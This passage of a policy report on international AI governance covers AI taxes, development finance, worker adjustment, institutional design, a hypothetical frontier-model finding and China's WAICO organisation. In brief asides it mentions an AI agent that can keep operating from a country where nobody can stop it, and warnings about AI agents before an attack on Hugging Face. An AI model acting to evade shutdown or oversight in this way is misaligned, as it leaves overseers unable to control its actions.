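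### Taxing profits where the customers are

The minimum tax does not help a country that has many AI users but no AI companies, because it raises tax where profits are already recorded. An earlier OECD plan would have let such countries tax some of the profits of groups with revenue above €20 billion. The countries where a group had customers would have divided the right to tax a quarter of its profit above 10 per cent of revenue. For an AI company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, they could have taxed $5 billion of the profit. A country with 1 per cent of the company's sales could have taxed $50 million of that, raising perhaps $12 million. Governments never signed the treaty that the plan required.

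Some countries tax the local revenue of large digital companies. Armitage and Perez report that the United States has used tariffs and the threat of a retaliatory tax to discourage such taxes. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Two negotiations could reopen the question of taxing the digital economy. According to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, members of the Inclusive Framework have asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on the subject. At the UN, governments are drafting a tax convention, due in 2027, with a protocol on services sold across borders. The United States withdrew from those talks in February 2025. Other countries could still agree on common rules for taxing AI services, but each would have to decide whether the revenue was worth the risk of American tariffs.

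### Loans for countries that lose income

The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay for imports or service foreign debts, usually in return for policy changes. Georgieva says the IMF will offer financial support on AI "when necessary" and within its core macroeconomic mandate. If an AI crash cut off foreign lending to poorer countries, the IMF could respond much as it has to earlier crises.

A permanent loss of exports is harder to manage. If foreign clients stopped buying $7.6 billion of Philippine office services a year, an IMF loan of that size would replace only one year's income. Countries start repaying an ordinary IMF loan after about three years, when the new industries that should earn the money may barely exist. In 2022 the IMF introduced a loan with 20 years to repay, intended for climate change and pandemics. It could extend this loan to AI, but borrowers would still have to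 repay money they needed because technology developed by others had succeeded.

The World Bank is better suited to slow adjustment because it finances power lines, schools and social protection over many years. Its president, Ajay Banga, has made jobs its central theme. The Bank estimates that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade or so, while their economies are on course to create only about 400 million jobs. In 2025 the Bank promoted "small AI", inexpensive tools that run on ordinary devices. These tools should help a farmer or nurse more than a share in a frontier model would.

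World Bank projects often take more than a year to prepare, which is too slow to help a town when its call centre closes. The Bank avoids this delay for natural disasters by approving credit in advance, so that a government can draw on it soon after declaring an emergency. An equivalent for AI could release money when a country's service exports fell by a set percentage. The country would not have to prove that AI caused the fall, which would avoid a long dispute.

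### Proposals to share the gains

Taxes and loans leave most of AI's profits with the companies and countries that earn them. Under a windfall clause, companies would promise to give away part of any extreme profits they might earn. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the proposal in 2020, when the promise seemed to cost almost nothing. In their example, a company gives away 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

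With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the first payment would fall due at a profit of $120 billion a year, which a few technology companies already earn or nearly earn. A profit of $200 billion would produce a donation of only $0.8 billion. At $2 trillion, the donation would be about $171 billion:

1% × $1,080 billion + 20% × $800 billion ≈ $171 billion

A company would have strong reasons to avoid a bill that large. It could record profits in another subsidiary, spend them on data centres or persuade the beneficiaries to accept less. OpenAI offers a partial precedent. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares. The non-profit may gain from the exchange, but the company changed its promise before the cap had cost any investor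 money. Shares transferred at the start, or a contract that an independent beneficiary can enforce in court, would be harder to undo.

A tax on compute would raise money without depending on goodwill. Ten million advanced chips running all year, taxed at 10 cents an hour each, would bring in about $8.8 billion. Governments could use the chip register that arms-control researchers propose to identify whom to tax. Data-centre owners would pay first and pass much of the cost on to their customers. However, the tax would fall equally on a company using AI to replace clerks and a hospital using it to look for tumours, and it would push data centres towards countries without one. In 2024, IMF staff advised against special taxes on AI, partly because such taxes could slow productivity growth.

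A tax on AI services is easier to collect. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that governments might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Many countries already charge value added tax on digital services from abroad. Kenya charges 16 per cent, though Kenyan consumers probably bear most of it. Neither tax sends money to places that lose work, such as Manila, because the revenue goes to the countries where the data centres and customers are.

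A global fund is meant to fill that gap. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended one in 2024, and Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for training, data and computing power in developing countries. Split evenly among 120 countries, this would give each $25 million, enough for about 800 H100 chips at 2025 prices if the country spent nothing on people or electricity. A university could do useful research with that many chips, but the money would not replace a lost export industry.

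| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Why the payer would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Companies with extreme profits | Beneficiaries named in the promise | A contract, if somebody can enforce it |
| Compute tax | Data-centre owners, then their customers | Governments that host data centres | National law |
| Tax on AI services | AI companies, then their customers | Governments where customers live | National law, unless fear of tariffs prevents it |
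| Global AI fund | Governments, companies and foundations | Developing countries | Reputation only |

The Montreal Protocol offers a better design for a fund. In 1990 its members created one that pays developing countries the extra cost of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals. Industrial countries contribute according to a fixed scale, and the fund has approved several billion dollars of projects. Industrial countries had a reason to pay because the treaty could not protect their own citizens unless China and India joined. An AI fund will probably stay small if it only redistributes money, but rich countries could have a similar reason to pay if they wanted something in return, such as inspection of data centres or prompt reports of incidents.

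### What trade adjustment schemes achieved

Governments have tried for decades to help workers who lose jobs to imports. Karen Dynan, Doug Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner compare AI with the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) reports that the surge eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US jobs from 2000 to 2007. In the economists' scenario for AI, about 3 million Americans, or 2 per cent of the labour force, would be out of work because of it at any given time.

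The main American scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, began in 1962 and stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. A government-funded evaluation published in 2012 compared participants with similar unemployed workers outside the scheme. Four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less, partly because they had spent so long in training.

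Benjamin Hyman later found more favourable results using a better comparison. Officials decided case by case whether imports had caused a layoff, and some were much more lenient than others, so it was almost chance which of two similar workers got help. Over ten years, those who got retraining earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. Their annual advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of the decade, perhaps because their skills went out of date. That could happen sooner with AI, since a course chosen this year may prepare people for work that models can do three years from now.

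The scheme's wage insurance looks more promising. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman and two colleagues found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years than workers just under 50. Wage insurance also does not require officials to guess which skills employers will want.

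Most workers who needed trade adjustment payments never got them. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in the places with the most competition from China, disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as trade adjustment payments. To qualify for trade adjustment, workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Showing that AI was the cause would be even harder. Employers already blame AI for layoffs that may have other causes, and they don't tell applicants when AI is the reason they weren't hired. Supporting displaced workers whatever the cause would avoid this problem.

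The closest thing to an international scheme is the European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund, created in 2007, which helps member states pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs. In 2021 the EU extended it to job losses from any major restructuring, including automation. But European auditors found in 2013 that payments took most of a year to arrive after an application, and that about a third of the money replaced income support that governments would have provided anyway. A global fund would face the same difficulties, with more members and less trust between them. National governments will have to run adjustment programmes themselves, though other countries can help pay for them.

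### A new economic body or stronger mandates

The case for a new body is that no existing organisation covers the whole problem. The Philippine government would have to discuss its lost exports with the IMF, retraining with the World Bank, workers' rights with the ILO, and the American companies' taxes with the OECD, where it is not a full member. A single organisation could handle these subjects together and give poorer countries an equal vote, which they lack at the IMF and World Bank.

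A new international body for managing economic disruption from AI would start without data, money or legal powers, and governments would have to agree to provide all three. The countries that collect most of the income from AI would have little reason to agree. Existing organisations already have what a new one would need. The IMF can require information from nearly every country, the World Bank has staff who know how to run a cash-transfer programme, and the ILO brings employers and unions into negotiations. A new body would probably spend its first years recruiting their staff.

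Stronger mandates are more practical, provided they don't require new treaties. The United States has more than 16 per cent of the votes at the IMF. That is enough to block any amendment to the founding agreement on its own, since amendments need 85 per cent, but not enough to block most ordinary board decisions. The board could ask staff to assess how AI investment in the United States and China affects other members, and the World Bank's board could approve a credit line for sudden export losses. American opposition would still matter a good deal. In 2025 Scott Bessent criticised the IMF for spending too much time on climate and social issues, so the IMF may have to justify its AI work on grounds of debt and financial stability.

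The tax problem comes from a disagreement about who should get the revenue, so better coordination would not solve it, and a new organisation would face the same disagreement. If any gap justifies a new institution, it is probably the lack of compensation for countries that lose export industries, though closing that gap depends more on finding donors than on creating another secretariat.

### Whether to act before the evidence is clear

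On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence appeal. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days.

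The statement calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study AI's effects and build institutions that steer it towards complementing people. *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (Wilson, 2026) notes that it proposes no specific laws or regulations. This helps explain why Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who disagree about much, could both sign it.

In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economist Noah Smith argues that employment rates for young and prime-age Americans are about the same as before ChatGPT, and that nobody can know in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, predicted the end of human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher salaries. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would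 be intervening before they had any idea what they were doing.

These are good arguments against choosing the kinds of AI that companies may develop. They apply much less to the international tools, most of which respond to effects on workers, taxes or trade, whatever AI turns out to do. Even some opponents of the statement want leaders to prepare. Andrew McAfee, a long-time co-author of the statement's organiser, Erik Brynjolfsson, argues in geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that existing institutions may be enough, but his alternative text asks leaders to build the capabilities "needed to respond quickly and effectively".

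Governments that wait for clearer evidence are also assuming that it will arrive in time. Elmendorf thinks that today's labour market is of very little use for predicting AI's effects in five or ten years. If he is right, the current calm is little evidence for or against mass unemployment later. International tools also take years to build. Governments agreed on the minimum tax in 2021, and the first countries applied it in 2024. If a similar agreement on AI took three years, governments that waited for a clear fall in employment would have no agreement in force for the three years after it.

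Governments can reduce this delay without committing to expensive policies now. If AI's effects turned out to be mild, collecting usage data and preparing credit lines would have cost little, while a compute tax or a large permanent fund would have been a bigger mistake. Governments could therefore draft the rules for a tax or fund but leave them unused until an agreed threshold is reached, such as a fall of two percentage points in labour's share of income across several large economies. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand would spare them from having to negotiate a response during a recession.

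## One agency or several

By late 2026 no single organisation was in charge of AI, and a government that wanted a say in every area had to attend many separate meetings. The summit on military AI was in A Coruña in February. The vote on platform work was in Geneva in June, as was the UN's Global Dialogue in July. The week after the Dialogue, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create another organisation. The IMF met in Bangkok in October, and the weapons negotiators met in Geneva in November. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for several partly overlapping regimes on one subject, with none in charge of the others. Governments could merge these regimes into one agency, or keep them apart and improve the links between them.

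### What one agency would offer

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare the two options using the history of trade, environmental and other regimes. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and find that it has advantages in political power and efficiency.

Their main example of power is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental policy has no comparable authority, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as replacements for chemicals that destroy ozone, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Its members did not agree to phase them down until almost three decades later.

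However, the WTO's power depended on its strongest member. Its appeals body lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest that the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank may simply have been expressions of American power. The United States voted against the members of the UN Scientific Panel, so an AI agency could not count on the American support those institutions had.

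The efficiency argument is strongest for small states. If each of the six meetings in 2026 took an official two weeks, including preparation and travel, a ministry with one AI specialist would lose about a quarter of that person's working year. The United States can send a different delegation to each meeting. Separate bodies also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts, and campaign groups can rarely afford to attend every meeting.

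One agency might also leave fewer gaps, since its officials could not refer a government's problem to another body. But governments leave some gaps deliberately. Over several drafts, they excluded military AI from the UN panel's work, and the same governments would write the new agency's mandate.

### Slow treaties and convenient forums

Central institutions take a long time to build. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 100,000 chips when talks opened would need only one after Kyoto's eleven years. The trend may not last that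 long, but a much slower one would still leave the treaty out of date.

A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and if it fails, it could discredit better proposals that come later. An ineffective body that survives may be worse, because governments can point to it as a reason not to create another.

Broad membership tends to weaken commitments. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Separate agreements let a government accept some rules and refuse others.

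Forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever body suits one's interests best, can help or harm. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. In 2019 the United States vetoed the Canadian and French plan for an AI panel at the Group of Seven, and the talks moved to the OECD. But supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines got a treaty after changing forums.

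Separate bodies sometimes learn to coordinate without anyone in charge. Many regional and sectoral trade agreements came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues discuss AI governance as a whole. The table applies their six considerations to three separate tasks, which they did not do.

| Consideration | Scientific assessment | Restraint of an arms race | Economic adjustment |
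|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Slightly favours one body, since a single report is harder to ignore | Favours one inspectorate with clear authority | Favours existing bodies, which already have money and legal powers |
| Efficiency and participation | Favours one body, since experts are scarce | Matters little while few states take part | Favours shared meetings, since small states have much to discuss |
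| Speed and brittleness | Favours a second report in case the first fails | Favours a small separate agreement | Favours several bodies, since each can start now |
| Breadth or depth | Broad membership costs little, since findings bind nobody | Favours strict rules among a few states first | Broad and fairly loose cooperation can work |
| Forum shopping | Mild harm, as governments quote the report they prefer | Serious harm if developers can move to the laxest rules | Mixed, since UN tax talks both press and duplicate the OECD's |
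| Coordination | Needs open citation of shared sources | Needs one set of definitions and thresholds | Needs comparable data more than a single owner |

The choice between one agency and several is too crude, as the case of restraint shows. Restraint needs strong central authority over inspections, which favors a single inspectorate. It also needs a small membership at first, which favors keeping that inspectorate out of a universal agency.

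### What different functions require

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identifies eight functions, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and then groups them into four possible bodies. A commission would build scientific consensus, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps inspect, a collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, and a safety project would do research. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such bodies would oversee.

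The bodies have different requirements. The commission needs a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers. Inspectors have to protect state secrets, or governments will refuse to admit them. The collaborative would try to spread AI widely, though it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for war, while the governance organisation would try to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Broad membership makes standards more widely acceptable but slows drafting.

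These differences are a good argument for separate rules and decision-makers, but they do not prove that the functions need separate organisations. Ho and colleagues do not claim that they do. They call the commission and the safety project an "obvious pairing" and accept that governments could divide the functions in other ways.

Nuclear history includes one example that supports separate agencies and one that supports a combined agency. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because critics did not trust the same agency to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still both promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use. Many countries joined partly because they wanted the technology, which helped inspectors gain access.

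Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to resemble climate governance, which includes two major treaties, the IPCC, the World Bank, special funds, the G20 and a network of cities. They argue that a similar arrangement suits AI because governments need progress on several fronts at once, different subjects call for different participants, and some work can begin without a treaty. They also warn that nobody coordinates the parts of such an arrangement and that dissatisfied countries can create rival bodies. Their example is cyberspace, where disagreement between major powers has badly fragmented governance.

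The forecast has held up well, but emissions have kept rising even as the climate complex has produced many institutions. High costs explain much of that failure, and a single climate agency would have faced them too. The comparison therefore suggests that governments usually end up with a regime complex, but it provides little evidence on whether a complex works better than a single agency.

### Best efforts, weakest links and sums

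A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to such goods combine in different ways. If each landowner on a low island builds part of the sea wall, everyone's protection depends on the lowest part. A new vaccine depends on the best laboratory, and the total cut in air pollution is the sum of each factory's cuts.

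Suppose three countries contribute 10, 4 and 1 units of effort, and the smallest contributor then raises its effort from 1 to 4.

| Kind of good | What counts | Benefit at first | Benefit after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | The largest contribution | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | The total | 15 | 18 |

Scientific assessment depends mostly on the single best effort, because one excellent report can inform every government and several mediocre ones cannot replace it. A few experts can therefore write the report. But readers also have to trust it, which is a reason to let many countries appoint the authors without asking every country to do the research.

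Restraint is only as effective as the least restrained party able to build a dangerous model. An agreement between the United States and China could work as long as they controlled nearly all frontier development. As the compute needed to build a dangerous model fell, more countries and groups could break the limits, and the agreement would have to add members. Negotiators could start with two members only if they also planned how the others would join.

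Economic adjustment is closer to a sum of each country's efforts. If Kenya retrains its clerks, Kenyans benefit even if Germany does nothing. Taxing mobile profits is an exception, since one country with very low rates can undermine the others. Emergency response combines two kinds of good. One alert service can warn everyone, but an AI agent can keep operating from any country where nobody can stop it.

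This reasoning supports different memberships for different tasks, but a single organisation could have those. The UN gives some decisions to a 15-member Security Council and others to a General Assembly of 193. A better reason for separate organisations is that a dispute over one task can spread to others within the same organisation. In 2026 the United States left the IPCC and opposed the UN panel's members, but still agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. If one agency had run all of this, the United States might have left the channel along with the panel.

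### A hypothetical finding and its timetable

The following case is invented. In March of some future year, evaluators at an American company find that its unreleased model can do most AI research unaided. It chooses experiments, writes the code and interprets the results about as well as the company's staff. By then a scientific panel exists, the United States and China have a basic agreement that provides for inspectors, and the economic organisations have the same powers as today.

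The times below are rough guesses, based on precedents where possible. The UN panel wrote its first report in about six weeks, changes under the Montreal Protocol bind members after about six months, and the minimum tax took just over two years from agreement to first use.

| Step | What it needs from others | What must stay secret | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national safety institute repeats the tests | Access from the developer | The model's weights and training methods | 2 to 4 weeks |
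| The two governments notify each other | A short technical summary | Security flaws in the laboratory | Days |
| The scientific panel publishes a brief | Test results, and totals of chips in use from inspectors | Details that would help others copy the method | 6 weeks |
| The two governments tighten their limits | A definition and a test from the panel; cost estimates from economists | Negotiating positions and intelligence sources | 6 months, or years for a new treaty |
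| Inspectors check compliance | Thresholds from the negotiators | Site layouts and company secrets | Weeks for known sites, longer for hidden ones |
| The FSB and IMF assess the markets | Notice that limits are coming | Anything that would move share prices, until publication | Days or weeks |
| Governments adjust training and taxes | Forecasts by occupation | Very little | 1 to 3 years or more |

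The panel would first have to say what "most" means. Suppose the model does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 20 per cent at their old speed. Research as a whole then becomes about 3.6 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

At that pace, the six months needed to change the limits would bring as much progress as roughly 21 months at the old rate. If the model did 95 per cent of the work, research would be almost seven times as fast, and the same six months would bring roughly 41 months of progress. Arms-control negotiators need this estimate much more than the headline. The panel in turn needs to know how many chips the company used, because a model that requires 100,000 chips to do the work of a hundred researchers is less alarming than one that requires 1,000 chips.

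The IMF would need a different explanation of what the finding means. A model that can do AI research may not be able to handle insurance claims, and employers may not let it. Faster research would make later job losses more likely, but the first economic effect might well be on share prices. They could rise on hopes of higher productivity, or fall if investors expected governments to stop the company's training runs. Officials would have to tell financial regulators about coming limits without letting traders find out.

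The secrets would also need to be kept for different lengths of time. Market information is sensitive for days and the location of a military data centre for years, while the weights of a dangerous model may need protection indefinitely. One agency could share information quickly, but a leak from any part of it would damage all the others. Separate bodies would contain leaks better but would probably lose time agreeing on what they could share. Klein and Patrick suggest a registry where developers report advances in civilian AI between assessments. It would give all three regimes an early, limited account of each advance.

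### Where the regimes would collide

Inspectors gain access by promising secrecy, which conflicts with the scientific practice of earning trust by publishing methods that others can check. In the hypothetical case, publishing the full test would help rivals train a similar model, but if it were kept secret, every other government would have to trust an American laboratory. The UN panel would face a further problem because its mandate excludes military AI, and a model that does AI research could presumably also help design weapons. A partial answer is to let a few experts from rival countries repeat the test at a secure site and publish only whether they agree.

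Limits on chips could conflict with efforts to share AI's benefits, because a UN programme could equip a university with machines that an arms-control treaty would restrict. Guterres's proposed AI fund, split among 120 developing countries, would give each enough money to buy about 800 H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 36 days, and Scher and colleagues would ban training at that level.

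The university could resolve the conflict by using the chips in a monitored data centre or renting time on someone else's. Ho and colleagues would go further and reward countries that join a governance regime with access to safe, advanced AI. That would give poor countries a reason to accept inspections, but it would also let the powers that control the chips threaten to withhold medical and educational tools. The agreement would therefore need to protect some basic access from political disputes.

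The third collision would affect the scientists. A company earning $50 billion a year from a model would lose about $4 billion if a finding led to a 30-day halt, and could afford to contest every paragraph. Its government might want the finding weakened, and a rival government might want it strengthened. Experts who would speak freely in a non-binding report could become very cautious if their choice of a word like "most" could halt an industry.

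The World Health Organization (WHO) experienced something similar in 2009, when it declared an influenza pandemic. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect with the declaration, and critics later accused drug companies of influencing the advisers. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to shield them from lobbying, which made people more suspicious. In 2011, an independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing.

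The ozone panels suggest that such pressure does not have to ruin an assessment, as long as the scientists only report what existing limits would achieve and governments decide on new ones. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a meeting within 30 days of a finding instead of an automatic ban. The negotiators could impose a short freeze in the meantime if they had agreed on its terms in advance and it did not depend on the panel's vote alone.

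### Firewalls, shared staff and review dates

A firewall separates people who have incompatible duties or secrets. For example, inspectors could give the scientific panel totals for each country without naming sites, and government officials would not be allowed to edit the panel's text. A firewall works inside one agency or between several, but it can also block warnings. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents did not reach the right people before the attack on Hugging Face, even though no firewall was in the way. A few named officials would therefore need permission to look at both sides in an emergency.

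A joint secretariat would help with cost and coordination. Since the early 2010s, one secretariat has served three treaties on hazardous waste, traded chemicals and long-lasting pollutants. Each treaty still has its own members, who make their own decisions, but the main meetings take place back to back. An AI secretariat could do the same for the UN's Global Dialogue, discussions of economic data and perhaps the incident-reporting rules, so that officials from a small ministry could make one trip instead of three. It should probably not handle inspections, because the United States and China would be reluctant to give military information to staff who also organise conferences. Combining the work also carries a risk, because all of it would suffer at once if the secretariat's largest donor withdrew.

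Fixed review dates deal with outdated rules. Cihon and colleagues recommend considering regular renegotiation, or sunset clauses that end a rule unless members renew it. The Montreal Protocol's reviews led to tighter limits, whereas New START's limits lapsed on their fixed date. What happens when members fail to agree therefore matters more than the date. For example, a compute threshold could fall by two-thirds every year unless the parties voted to stop it, so those who wanted looser rules would need to find a majority.

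These remedies work best together, because a firewall protects the scientists and a joint secretariat reduces the number of meetings a small country has to attend, but neither does both. They make separate regimes considerably more attractive, because governments can adopt all three without first agreeing on who would run a global AI agency.

### China's new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. No member of the Group of Seven or the European Union was among them, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. The number of signatories later grew to 38, and in November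 China became the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部* (2026).

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. The paper scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. The paper found that WAICO would be the only standing organisation to combine open membership, no test of political values and a focus on development.

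The scoring is somewhat biased towards the researchers' conclusion. The formula adds three qualities and subtracts two, so a body that stressed all five equally would score +1 and appear to lean towards development. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO on its stated intentions before it had done anything. The gap they describe still seems real, because Western-led bodies have mostly concentrated on rights and safety, while many poorer governments want computers and trained staff.

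The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That is about 37 places for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. This would help a small digital ministry but hardly change a national economy. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists other planned work, including shared technology, joint research and help in coordinating national strategies, with the UN as the central platform. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

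There is also a substantial case for seeing WAICO as a rival. Guey and colleagues themselves describe "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. In Shanghai, Xi criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI, presumably with American chip controls in mind. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that observers also see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips.

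China has nevertheless invited its competitors. Its ambassador in Washington asked the United States to join in November 2026. Beijing has also invited the European Commission, according to unnamed sources cited in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026). The EU already belongs to Pax Silica. An invitation is easy to make, but it does distinguish WAICO from a closed alliance.

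Cihon and colleagues suggest judging overlapping bodies by whether their rules conflict, whether they work together and whether they fill gaps. WAICO adds some training capacity and has promised to work with the UN. It has no record of rules that could conflict with those of other bodies. It also doesn't duplicate an arms-control body, since its announced tasks don't include inspections or limits on frontier models. It formed quickly, perhaps because it asked so little of its members.

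The rivalry could develop gradually through ordinary technical decisions. If WAICO trained officials on Chinese models and recommended Chinese safety tests, their ministries might later buy systems that met those tests. The Business Times argues that the organisation could influence how the world uses AI in this way without official authority. Such competition would be useful if the tests were good and other bodies could examine them, but harmful if governments had to choose between two incompatible sets of rules to get chips or cloud services.

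For now, WAICO looks more like a modest addition to existing institutions than a replacement for any of them. It would face a harder test if the United States and China agreed on chip limits and inspectors then found undeclared chips in a WAICO member country. The other members could support the inspectors or use WAICO to argue that the rules had never applied to them.
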